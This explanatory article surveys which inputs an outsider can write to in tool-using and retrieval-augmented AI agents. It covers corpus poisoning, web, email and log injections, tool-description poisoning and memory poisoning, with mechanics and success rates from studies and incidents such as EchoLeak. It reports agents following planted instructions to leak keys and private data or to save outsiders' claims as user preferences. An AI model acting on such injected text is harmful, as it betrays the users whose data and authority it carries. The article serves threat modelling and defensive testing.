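# Which inputs an attacker controls in tool-using and retrieval-augmented AI agents

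## How does an outsider's text reach an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly reads inputs, calls tools such as a web browser or an email client, and acts on the results. A plain chatbot takes one input and returns one reply, while agents also keep memory across sessions, plan over many steps, call outside tools and exchange messages with other agents. Chu (2026) argues in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that each of these additions gives an attacker more opportunities. Much of the text an agent reads comes from people other than its user. If one of them plants instructions in that text, the agent may carry them out. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection.

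Suppose an employee has an office assistant, an agent that reads the employee's inbox and can send replies. It also searches an index of documents shared across the company and browses the web. It opens and edits files and runs commands in a code repository. It keeps notes between sessions, including preferences the employee has mentioned. It sends longer questions to a second agent, which researches them and returns a written answer. The employee types "find out what the supplier wants changed in the contract and draft a reply", then leaves for lunch while the agent works.

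### Once round the loop

The model only turns inputs into text. The software around it, called the harness, builds the model's input, runs the tools and assigns each message a role such as "user" or "tool". The context is all the text and images the model receives at one step. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the office assistant would work in much the same way.

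The context starts with a system message, which carries standing instructions. A list of the available tools is next, and each tool has a tool description, which is text that explains what the tool does and how to call it. The employee's request comes last, after further instructions, some of them from configuration files, and a note on the current folder.

Some agents add a retrieval step at this point. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the request and adds the best matches to the context before the model answers. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats retrieval as an optional step in a six-step loop, which returns to the retrieval step after every tool call.

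The model then generates text, which is either a final message that ends the turn or a tool call consisting of a tool's name and arguments. For example, the assistant might call its email tool with the supplier's name as a search term. The harness runs the search, appends the tool output (here, the matching emails) to the context, and sends the full context back to the model. The model may then generate another tool call to fetch an attachment or search the shared index for the old contract, and the loop repeats. Bolin points out that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in one turn.

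Text that enters this way tends to stay in the prompt. Codex begins each new prompt with the previous one, unchanged, so that the server can reuse earlier computation. A supplier's email that arrives at the second step is therefore still in the prompt at the fortieth, when the model may be deciding whether to send something. When the conversation outgrows the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle at once, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. In early versions of Codex, the model wrote a summary that became the new input. An outsider's text could influence that summary even if none of its words appeared there.

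He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, put the loop into symbols. The context at step t is

Hₜ = (T, A₁ … Aₜ₋₁, O₁ … Oₜ₋₁),

where T is the user's task, each A is an action the agent has taken, and each O is an observation, meaning whatever the tools returned. The model then samples its next action from a probability distribution that depends on the context, Aₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ). The attacker in this account cannot touch the user's task, the system prompt or the model's weights. All the attacker does is replace some observation Oₜ with a doctored O′ₜ. That changes the next context, and the same model with the same weights now draws its action from a different distribution. Nobody has broken into anything.

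The formula omits some inputs that matter here. In it, the attacker's text can arrive only as an O, and there is no separate term for tool descriptions or for notes that a harness loads from an earlier session.

### Where the tools come from

A company rarely writes all of its agent's tools. Many tools now connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI assistants to the systems that store data. The AI company Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 (Anthropic, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, 2024). In July 2026, the MCP project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

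The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has three parts. The host is the application that contains the agent. It opens one client for each connection, and each client talks to exactly one server, a program that offers tools, data and prompt templates. According to the MCP project's design principles, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and the host is responsible for enforcing this. The rule helps keep the user's data from servers that don't need it, but it offers much less protection against text that a server sends to the agent, because the host gathers material from all of its servers for a single model.

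A server supplies both the output of its tools and the tool descriptions that the model reads before any call. In Bolin's example, a weather tool from an outside server appears in the same list and in the same format as Codex's built-in tools. Servers can also change their list of tools during a conversation.

### One sequence of tokens

Message roles are supposed to determine which text an agent treats as instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranks system messages above developer messages and developer messages above user messages. Tool outputs and quoted text inside other messages rank lowest, with "No Authority". The harness adds each tool's response as a new message with the tool role, so in principle the assistant can use an email in the employee's inbox as information but should never take orders from it.

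The model receives its input as tokens, which are words or pieces of words that software has turned into numbers. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for developers who use open models, explains that software flattens the list of messages into one sequence and often inserts control tokens to show where a message begins and which role it has. The result is "still just a sequence of tokens", with the system prompt, the employee's request and the supplier's email one after another.

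Developers have largely solved a similar problem in databases, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and a badly written application runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the user's text to the database through a separate channel, so that the database engine cannot treat it as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, so a role marker affects the prediction, but so does all the other text. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the problem, and advises developers to limit what an agent's tools can do on the assumption that somebody will sometimes fool the model.

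Any weight the markers carry comes from training. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes one method. Each training conversation contains conflicting instructions from a higher-ranking and a lower-ranking role, and a short program checks whether the model's reply obeyed the higher-ranking one. After this training, a version of GPT-5 Mini improved from 0.76 to 0.91 on a test in which user messages try to override the developer's. It stayed at 0.86 on another test, which sets system messages against developer messages. It also got better at resisting instructions in tool outputs. Such training makes the model more likely to follow the ranking, but does not enforce it the way an operating system enforces file permissions.

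*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) also provides some evidence that how a text sounds affects the role a model assigns to it more than the text's label does. The researchers trained probes (simple classifiers) to identify that role from the model's internal activity. They trained them on identical web text wrapped in the markers for five different roles, so the probes could learn only from the effect of the markers. They then put messages written by real users inside tool markers. Across four open models, the probes gave "user" a probability of 76 to 88%, and "tool" was always below 20%.

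In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the attack worked 2% of the time when the model registered the planted command least strongly as user text, and 70% of the time when it did so most strongly. In a separate test, all but one of the models complied with ordinary injections in at most 2% of runs. When the planted text also imitated a more trusted role, the success rate rose to between 56 and 70%.

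Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist injections mostly by recognising familiar attacks, and hardly at all by tracking where text came from. OpenAI reports that its training carries over to attacks the model had not encountered before, which seems to conflict with that conclusion. Both may be right, because a model can learn to recognise a broad family of attacks and still track sources poorly. Ye and colleagues probed only open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how far their finding extends to the largest commercial systems. Neither result supports relying on role markers to stop injections.

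Developers also cannot simply have the agent disregard whatever its tools return, because the employee wants the assistant to act on the supplier's email. Wang and colleagues call such jobs context-dependent tasks, and they found that many defences look good on existing benchmarks because they suppress the material these tasks require. In an example from He and colleagues, a user asks the agent to read a web page and then email Alice if the page is in English and Bob if it is not. The page's author can legitimately determine which of them gets the email, but getting the agent to write to Carol would be an attack. In the extreme case, a user tells the agent to complete a to-do list in a file that an attacker can edit, and the attacker can direct the agent without any trickery. Whether a sentence counts as data or as an instruction therefore depends partly on what the user has delegated, and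 inspecting the sentence will not always settle it.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who might write something that gets the model to drop its restrictions or reveal its hidden instructions. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in content that the agent reads while serving an honest user. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One applicant, who needs no access to the recruiter's system, includes hidden text in the application telling the model to approve the candidate.

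Earlier research had assumed that whoever attacked a model was also prompting it. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) showed that once companies connected models to search engines and email, outsiders could attack a model by placing text where it would read it. The team demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on test applications that the team built on GPT-4.

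Greshake and colleagues placed some of their payloads (the text or other content an attacker plants) on web pages that a search could retrieve. Bing Chat could also read the page open in the user's browser, and it picked up instructions there that were invisible to the user. Other routes were code repositories and email, which helps the attacker because nobody has to search for the payload. They also described a borderline case, in which an honest user copies text from an attacker's website and pastes it into the chat, so the attacker's text arrives under the user's role.

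They compared reading untrusted text to running untrusted code, because planted text could determine which tools the model called next. They also predicted that an email could make an assistant forward it to other people, and that planted instructions could persist between sessions if the model copied them into its memory. The office assistant has the email access and lasting memory that these attacks require.

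Researchers do not fully agree on where to draw the line between the categories. Greshake and colleagues include poisoned documents fetched by a retrieval tool under indirect injection, while Wang and colleagues put retrieved documents in a separate "supply-chain" category with training data.

### Stating and scoring an attack

Anyone who tests an agent against such attacks needs a threat model, a description of what the attacker can write, knows, observes and wants. The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. He and colleagues score an attempt by checking whether the agent made the tool calls the attacker wanted and, where they can, by inspecting what those calls changed. By this rule, an assistant that mentions a planted instruction in its summary but does not act on it counts as having withstood the attack. The rule also leaves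 out attacks that aim only to distort what the agent writes, such as a biased review of a paper.

An attack success rate (ASR) means little without its threat model. The defence built by He et al. had an ASR of 0% against fixed payloads. When the attacker knew the defence and the user's task, and could watch the agent's responses and repeatedly revise the payload, its ASR rose to 6.6% with Google's Gemini 2.5 as the model. The ASRs of other defences that had done well against fixed payloads rose to between 29.5% and 82.0%.

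In both tests, the attacker wrote to the output of the agent's tools. The tests differed in the attacker's knowledge and persistence. But the office assistant also reads tool descriptions, its own old notes and the second agent's answers, and an attack that fails through one input may work through another. A control point is a place where an attacker can write or alter content that may enter the agent's context. Which of the assistant's inputs can someone other than the employee write to, and how should that affect testing?

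## What can an attacker write in documents, web pages, emails and files?

Most of what the office assistant reads during a task comes from other people, in shared documents, web pages, emails and files. To judge the risk from each, a tester needs to know who can write to it, how much of it they control, what makes the agent read it and how long it stays available. Someone who can edit one line of a page that the agent opens every morning may be more dangerous than someone who owns a website that the agent never visits.

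### Documents in a searchable collection

Outsiders can often get text into a collection like the assistant's shared index without breaking in. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) describes two ways. If the index includes pages from the public web, an attacker can publish a page and wait for the software to collect it. If it includes product reviews or support tickets, the attacker can submit one as any customer would. Researchers call planting text this way corpus poisoning.

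The attacker usually controls a whole document, but the agent may never read it. Delivery, which means that the agent reads the planted content, depends here on the retrieval tool. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions that a planted text must meet. The retrieval condition is that the tool returns the text among its k results for the question (often k = 5). The generation condition is that the model gives the attacker's chosen answer when it has that text as its context.

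Retrieval tools commonly rank texts with an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software compares the question's list with each document's list and returns the k documents with the highest similarity scores. A planted text P therefore meets the retrieval condition for a question q when

sim(q, P) > sₖ,

where sₖ is the score of the clean document in k-th place.

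Suppose the employee asks how much notice the company must give to end the supplier's contract, and the five best clean documents score 0.82, 0.79, 0.76, 0.74 and 0.71 (invented figures). One planted text is retrieved if it scores above 0.71, replacing the fifth document. To take two of the five places, an attacker needs two texts that both score above 0.74, and to take all five, five texts that all score above 0.82. In general, with k places, n planted texts are all retrieved when the lowest-scoring one scores above the clean document ranked k − n + 1.

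Zou and colleagues began each planted text with the target question, to make the text as similar to the question as possible, and followed it with a short false passage that supported the attacker's answer. They planted five of these texts for each of 100 questions in a collection of 2,681,468 passages from Wikipedia. The attacker could not see the collection or query the retrieval tool or the model. Google's PaLM 2 still gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions.

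The attack rarely succeeded when the planted text was designed only to be retrieved or only to steer the model. When the researchers planted just the question, the tool retrieved it every time, but the attack succeeded only 3% of the time. When they planted a string optimised only to steer the model, the tool never retrieved it and the attack succeeded 2% of the time.

The attack succeeded more often when more of the five retrieved texts were malicious. It succeeded 48% of the time with one malicious text, 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five. For a single planted text, the overall success rate is therefore roughly the chance of retrieval multiplied by 0.48. If the tool retrieves the text for nine questions in ten, the attacker gets the desired answer to about 43% of all questions.

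Those texts contained false statements and no instructions, so they had to outweigh the clean documents retrieved with them. An attacker can instead write an instruction to ignore the other documents, but it is harder to get retrieved. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, planted one instruction at a time in eleven standard collections, and without special preparation it never reached the top five results. They then used an automatic search to find a short prefix that would make the instruction more similar to a particular question. With a prefix of five to ten tokens, the instruction reached the top five almost every time in seven of the collections. When retrieved, it made most of the eleven open models they tested give a fixed answer to nearly every question.

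Chang and colleagues found that the attack's success depended on how closely the clean documents matched the question (sₖ in the formula above), and they saw no clear effect from the size of the collection. A question that the company's documents barely cover is easier to attack than one they answer well. The attacker also needs to know or guess which embedding model the tool uses. Prefixes built for one small open model got the text retrieved only 10% of the time when the tool used OpenAI's model.

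Many current systems also process documents more heavily than the one Zou and colleagues attacked. They split documents into chunks, retrieve individual chunks, and pass them to a reranker, a second model that takes the question and each chunk together as input and reorders the chunks. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the PoisonedRAG attack on such a system with GPT-4o, and its success rate dropped from 88% to 13%. Chunking often separates the part of a planted document that resembles the question from the part that contains the false answer, and rerankers rank passages higher if they answer the question on their own.

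An attacker can adapt to this. Nie and colleagues wrote passages that each made sense alone and tuned them against a reranker similar to the target's. They reached 92%, compared with 56% without the tuning. Chunking and reranking make the attack require more skill and knowledge, but they don't change who can write to the index. A tester who tries only the 2024 attack and sees it fail learns little about the current risk.

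Attackers also need fewer documents than before. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one text per question, and *ToxicRAG* (2026) uses a single document of plain false statements. A filter that looks for instructions would miss such a document because it contains none.

It is less clear whether an agent that searches many times is easier to attack than a system that searches once. *SoK* (2026), a review of agents that retrieve repeatedly, argues that each search gives the agent another chance to retrieve planted content. But when Zou and colleagues tried their attack on an agent, it succeeded on 72%, 58% and 52% of questions in three test sets, compared with 97%, 99% and 91% in a system that searches once. One likely reason is that the agent wrote its own search terms, which did not match the question the attacker had prepared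 for.

Once in the index, a document can affect every user whose question retrieves it. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that it persists across queries and sessions. Correcting the original may not correct the indexed copy. Zou and colleagues also attacked a chatbot that ran on a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018. If a malicious edit was live when such a copy was made, it would remain in the copy after an editor reverted it on Wikipedia.

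### Web pages

The owner of a website controls all of its text, code and images and can change them at any time, but still has to get the agent to visit through a search result, a link or the user's request. Someone who posts a review or fills in a profile on another company's site controls only a small part of the page. However, agents already visit that site, so a rule that blocks unknown websites will not stop them. An advertiser controls the content of the ad slot they buy, but usually has little say over the rest of the page.

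Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, tested this partial control on copies of six sites, including Amazon, Gmail and LinkedIn. They put their payloads where users can normally write, such as a post, a profile's "About" section or the location field of a calendar event. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted link or button leading to another site, and six models did so in 25% of runs on average. One click matters because the attacker then controls everything on the next page.

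The test allows the attacker somewhat more than real sites usually do. The payloads averaged 787 characters, and many included a button, which worked more than three times as often as a link. Real sites limit the length of many fields and rarely let a reviewer add a working button. A tester who notes that an attacker can edit the location field should therefore also record how much text the field accepts, whether it allows links and formatting, and whether the page shows all of the text.

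Partial control has also been enough against real products. Korgul and colleagues cite a case in which instructions in Reddit posts misled Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in AI agent. In another case, a researcher planted text in an issue on the code-hosting site GitHub, and the text led OpenAI's browsing agent, Operator, to a site that collected the user's private data. Posts can also reach an agent that doesn't visit the page, if software has copied them into a searchable collection. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) is a benchmark for that route.

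The harness determines what the agent receives from a page. It may pass on the page's HTML code, a simplified text version in Markdown format, the accessibility tree (an outline that browsers produce for screen readers) or a screenshot. White text on a white background is in the code but can't be seen in a screenshot. A screenshot does show words inside a picture, but the code may contain only the address of the picture file. An attacker who can edit text but not upload images can therefore reach only some of the agents that read the page.

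*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects injections from pages that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers used these to build 32,187 pairs of test pages, each with one attacked page and one clean copy. The full benchmark covers twelve kinds of website, from news articles to forums and shared documents, and eighteen positions on the page. It shows that people plant injections on live sites, but not how common this is, because the researchers started from pages that automatic filters had already selected.

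Chen and colleagues warn that converting a page from one form to another can remove or alter an injection. They required every injection to appear in all four forms, and moved any that did not to another place on the page. Their benchmark therefore does not measure how often conversion happens to protect an agent. Korgul and colleagues found only small differences in attack success between code, accessibility trees and screenshots, but their payloads were ordinary visible text, most of which would probably survive conversion.

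### Email, calendar invitations and chat

Anyone who knows an employee's address can send them an email, and the sender controls the whole message and its attachments. The sender of a calendar invitation can write its title, location and description. Chat is often more restricted, since many companies admit only staff and invited guests.

Whether the assistant reads an email depends on what the employee asks for. If the employee asks for a summary of today's mail, the assistant will open all of it. If it searches the mailbox instead, a planted email has to compete with genuine ones, much as a document does in the shared index. Chang and colleagues criticise earlier tests for having the user ask about the "latest email" when the attacker had written it. In their own test, the user asked about a common subject that many genuine emails covered. One planted email still got GPT-4o, working in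 a team of agents, to send out secret login keys in about 80% of trials.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, had a vulnerability of this kind. Anybody could write to Copilot's inputs, even though only employees could use it. The security firm Aim Security discovered the vulnerability (CVE-2025-32711) and named it EchoLeak. Ravia (2025) gives the firm's account in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

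The attacker emailed an employee from any address. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot searched for relevant material through Microsoft Graph, which gave it access to the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and chat history. If the email seemed relevant, it entered Copilot's context along with the company's own documents. Instructions in the email could then make Copilot leak anything else in that context, including earlier messages in the chat.

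Ravia and his colleagues didn't know how Copilot chose which emails to retrieve, so they wrote one very long email about many ordinary workplace subjects. They assumed that the software would split it into chunks and that each chunk could match a different question. Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics.

Researchers call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the employee did not need to open the email or click on a link. The employee did need to use Copilot at least occasionally, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). The paper's timeline says that Aim reported the problem in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both made it public on 11 June. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer, so EchoLeak is evidence that a widely deployed product was vulnerable to this kind of attack, but not that anyone was harmed. Microsoft rated its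 severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gives it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw, found before EchoLeak, that also started with an email but required the user to click a link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. In ShadowLeak, which researchers reported to OpenAI in June 2025, an email with visually hidden instructions could reach ChatGPT's Deep Research agent if the user had connected it to Gmail. OpenAI fixed this in August.

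An email stays in the mailbox until someone deletes it, so a search can turn up a message months after the employee ignored it. Attachments and other work files may last even longer. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists vendor instructions, compliance memos, checklists and audit notes among the files that an attacker might influence without compromising any software.

In one study, planted memos claimed that a form required personal details, such as the user's age and income, when the agent's rules restricted the use of those details. The memos did not ask the agent to do anything outside its task. In 120 trials with invented users, five model configurations put protected details into a tool call in 21% to 75% of sessions. A memo like this would look much like the supplier paperwork that the office assistant regularly reads.

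### Repositories, error messages and logs

On a public code repository, anyone with an account can usually open an issue or propose a change. Maintainers decide whether to accept a change, but an agent that helps them review it reads the text before they decide. A software package's author controls every file in it, including the documentation, and those files reach each project that installs the package. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) mentions an attack of this kind on Amazon's coding assistant, in which someone inserted a prompt into a code editor extension instructing the assistant to delete stored data and shut down servers.

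When a user's input causes an error, software often copies that input into the error message and saves it in a log. An ordinary user can therefore get text into a company's logs by typing something that makes the application fail. If the company has an agent that reads logs and repairs faults, that text enters the agent's context. Shah also lists the output of installed packages, replies from outside services and contributions to automated build systems as ways to get text into an agent's context.

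LogJack is a set of 42 log entries, error reports and similar records, of which 32 contain an attack and ten are harmless. Shah gave them to eight models in April 2026, five times each, and intercepted any commands before they could run. When the agent's instructions allowed it to fix problems, the share of attack runs in which it issued the planted command word for word ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2% for Llama 3.3 70B. When the instructions limited it to investigating and reporting, Llama's rate dropped to 30% and no other model exceeded 2%.

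Llama also issued dangerous commands in 44% of runs on the harmless records. So its high score reflects a general tendency to act on whatever it reads in a log, which an attacker can exploit without a clever payload.

In Shah's threat model, any regular user could carry out the attack, but that fits only some of the records. A user who triggers an error controls part of one message, while several records are complete incident reports with a cause and a recommended repair. To write one of those, an attacker would probably need access to a build system or another program that produces such reports. The 86.2% success rate pools all of these cases, so it is not the rate for an anonymous user.

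The text around a payload can help the attacker even though the attacker did not write it. In a real log entry, the company's own software supplies the timestamp, severity level and service name. Microsoft's filter for prompt injections flagged one of the 32 attacks and Google's flagged none, but both caught the same payloads when Shah removed the log formatting. In one model's output, the stated reason for running a planted command was that the log documented the solution.

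The table compares these kinds of content. The entries describe typical arrangements, and a particular company's settings may be stricter or looser.

| Content | Who can write to it | How much they control | What makes the agent read it | How long it stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents in a shared index | Website owners, wiki editors, customers whose reviews or tickets the company indexes, insiders | A whole document or a passage | A question similar enough to win one of the top k places | Until someone removes it and updates the index |
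| The attacker's own website | Its owner | All text, code and images | A search result, a link or the user's request | As long as the owner likes |
| Posts, reviews, comments and profiles on other sites | Anyone with an account | One field, within the site's limits | A task that involves the page | Until the author or a moderator removes it |
| Advertisements | Anyone who pays and meets the advertising rules | One slot on the page | A visit to a page that shows the advertisement | Until the campaign ends |
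| Emails and calendar invitations | Anyone with the address | A whole message, or the fields of an invitation | A request to check the inbox or calendar, or a matching search | Until someone deletes it |
| Chat messages | Staff and invited guests, sometimes outsiders | A whole message | A request to read the chat, or a matching search | As long as the company keeps its chat history |
| Work files from outside | Suppliers, auditors and others who send documents | A whole file or a section | A task that uses the file | As long as the company keeps the file |
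| Issues and proposed code changes | Anyone with an account, if the repository is public | A whole issue or proposal | A request to fix the issue or review the change | Often indefinitely, even after someone closes it |
| Software packages | The package's author and maintainers | Every file in the package | Work on a project that has installed it | Until the project removes or replaces that version |
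| Error messages and logs | Anyone whose input can cause an error | Usually a piece of one message | An investigation of the fault | Until the company deletes old logs |

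## Which inputs look internal but can still be written by an outsider?

The office assistant also reads its tool descriptions, its own saved notes and its research agent's answers. Outsiders can influence all of this text, though designers often treat it as part of the system because it sits close to the standing instructions, the assistant wrote it, or it came from another agent that the company runs. It is useful to compare the difficulty of influencing this text with that of sending an email, which requires only an address.

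### Tool descriptions and skill files

The model reads a tool's description before any call, so the publisher who wrote it can influence tasks in which the agent never uses that tool. Researchers use the term "tool poisoning" for a publisher hiding instructions in the description.

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured how often tool poisoning works. They collected 353 real tools from 45 live MCP servers and used language models to help write 1,348 test cases, which they checked by hand. In each case, the agent had the tools of one real server, one extra tool with a poisoned description, and an ordinary request from a user. The attack succeeded only if the agent used one of the real tools to do the harm, such as a file-reading tool to open a private key. An attacker has good reason to use the real tools, because a company may restrict what a new tool can do, but the tools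 it already trusts have the permissions the attacker needs.

Attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average across twenty model settings, and most often against OpenAI's o1-mini (72.8%). The most successful attacks changed one detail of an action the user had requested, such as the recipient of an email (46.7%). Attacks that posed as a background check and demanded an extra action succeeded less often (26.7%). Models rarely refused, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in under 3% of cases. Turning on the reasoning mode of one small model, Qwen3-8B, raised the attack success rate from 14.0% to 41.8%, which the researchers attribute to better instruction-following.

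All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to current models. The scoring also understates the danger, because it counts an attack as failed if the agent calls the poisoned tool itself, which is less stealthy. This happened in 18.9% of failed attacks. In a real deployment, the call would go to the attacker's server, along with whatever data the agent included.

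An attacker may instead want the agent to choose the malicious tool over honest ones. An agent with a large library of tools often can't fit every description into its context, so a retrieval step shortlists k tools and the model picks one. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, attacked both steps with a method they call ToolHijacker. Their attacker publishes a single tool on an open platform that feeds the agent's library. The attacker can't see the library, the retrieval software, the model or the users' wording, and so builds a mock agent and searches for the description t that maximises

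(1/m) Σᵢ 1[E(qᵢ, Topₖ(qᵢ; D ∪ {t})) = t].

Here q₁ to qₘ are invented requests for the same task, D is a set of mock tools, Topₖ is the shortlist, and E is the model's choice from it. The bracket equals 1 when the model chooses the attacker's tool and 0 otherwise, so the formula gives the share of invented requests for which the attack works. Five such requests were enough.

The malicious tool's description has one part that gets the tool onto the shortlist and another that leads the model to choose it, much like the planted texts in PoisonedRAG. On one task, with only the first part, the tool always reached the shortlist, but GPT-4o chose it 5% of the time. With both parts, GPT-4o chose it 99% of the time. Over seven tasks with 100 phrasings each, GPT-4o chose the malicious tool 96% of the time when the library held 199 honest tools, and 85% of the time when it held 9,650. Across the eight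 models and two versions of the attack, success rates ranged from 70% to 100%.

ToolHijacker's rates measure only whether the agent picks the attacker's tool. The harm depends on what the tool does and what the company lets it do. The attack also assumes that the library accepts tools from an open platform, which a company with a short approved list would not allow.

Shi and colleagues point out that an MCP server can change a tool's description after the agent has approved it. A review at installation therefore covers only the text the server sent at that time. *ToolTweak* (2025) cites earlier research in which a description from an MCP server influenced how an agent used other tools. By changing a description after approval, which is known as a "rug pull", the researchers could read secrets and private messages.

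Outsiders can also influence skill files. A skill file contains steps for a type of task, and the agent loads and follows them when a request seems to match. If the company gets the file from outside, the publisher writes those steps and may be able to change them in an update. Some agents also write skill files based on their own completed tasks, so an outsider who influences a task can influence the resulting file without publishing anything.

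Reaching a particular employee through a tool description usually takes more work than sending an email. The attacker has to either get the company to connect a new tool or take over one it already uses. If the assistant draws on an open catalogue, publishing a tool there may be enough. But where the harness loads every description at the start of a session, the attacker's text reaches the assistant every time, while an email's text does so only if the assistant opens the email.

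### Notes the agent saved earlier

The formula for the agent's context in *AttriGuard* had no term for memory. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, supply one. If Mₜ is the agent's memory after session t, then

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ) and cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ).

τₜ is everything that happened in session t, including tool outputs, and U is whatever the memory software does to save it. When the user makes a new request xₜ, the search function ρ selects saved material cₜ, and the harness adds it to the context. An outsider who can write to a single tool output can therefore influence M, and through it the context of every later session.

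In one example, an email falsely states that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the statement as a preference might leak every later invoice, even after the user deletes the email.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, list four ways that text gets into long-term memory:

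- The agent obeys an instruction to remember something.
- It follows a standing policy to save whatever seems relevant.
- It saves a summary when the context fills up or a session ends.
- It turns a completed task into a skill.

In this threat model, the attacker can only write content that the agent will process, such as a web page or an email. The attacker can't read or edit the agent's memory, pose as the user or see which model the agent runs on.

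They linked these four channels to nine weaknesses in models, prompts and software. For example, standing policies are often vague, and usually nothing checks an entry after the model decides to save it and before it is stored. They then tested six kinds of attack on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, with 3,240 test cases. The table gives the share of attempts in which the agent saved the attacker's content, and the share of those in which the content affected a later session.

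| Attack | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: later effect | HERMES: saved | HERMES: later effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Order that takes effect when the user says yes to something | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Repetition, so that a summary keeps the content | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| Plausible statement of fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
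| Invented record of an earlier success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Task that the agent turns into a skill | not possible | not possible | 58.3% | 61.7% |

Dash and colleagues' "attack success rate" covers only the saving step, and it averaged 34.25% on OpenClaw and 66.67% on HERMES. Multiplying the success rates of the two steps for each attack and averaging the results gives the chance that an attempt changes the agent's later behaviour, which is about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES. Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the difference comes from their design. HERMES saves more readily and puts its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent calls a search tool.

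Like the false documents in ToxicRAG, the plausible statements of fact contain no instructions that a filter could detect. For example, a statement might claim that employees normally re-enter their password at a certain address. OpenClaw rarely saved such statements, but HERMES usually did. The study used only one model. In the email, chat and web tests, the researchers put the attacker's text directly next to the user's question, so those results assume that the text has already reached the agent.

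Yang and colleagues followed one poisoned tool result through long series of tasks, using GPT-5.6-Luna and five memory systems. Four of the systems saved some form of the payload nearly every time, but the agent did not always read it again. Graphiti, which organises memory as a network of facts, saved it in 98% of runs but retrieved it in only a third of later tasks. The attacker achieved the goal in at least one later task in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the memory system. When the researchers tuned the payload to each system, this rose to 30% to 71%.

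Most of these runs started with an empty memory, which favours the attacker. When the researchers first loaded about 50 ordinary conversations, all five systems retrieved the payload less often, because memory held more material that could be retrieved instead. The attack then never succeeded in a later task on Letta, but it still succeeded at least once in 45% of runs on Memora. Tests on a fresh installation may therefore overestimate the danger to an employee who has used the assistant for a year.

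An attacker who can email an agent may need no further access to write to its memory. This takes more steps than an attack through the inbox alone, because the agent must save the email's content and later retrieve it for a relevant task. But the content can take effect long after the attacker sent it, and the agent then reads it as its own note.

### Summaries that lose track of who said what

A note such as "The user lives in Seattle" could have come from the user or from a stranger's web page. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested whether agents keep track of where a claim came from. They wrote 350 pairs of conversations, and both conversations in a pair contained the same claim. In one the user stated it, and in the other it came from a source with no authority on the matter, such as a tool or an outside report. The agent later had a task that depended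 on the claim.

Researchers tested seven sets of instructions for writing memories with each of seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model sometimes saved an outsider's claim as if it had the user's authority. In the other, it saved none of the outsider's claims at all. On average, models gave the claim the user's authority in 17.8% of cases, and they avoided this mostly by leaving the claim out (74.0%) rather than saving it with its proper source (8.2%).

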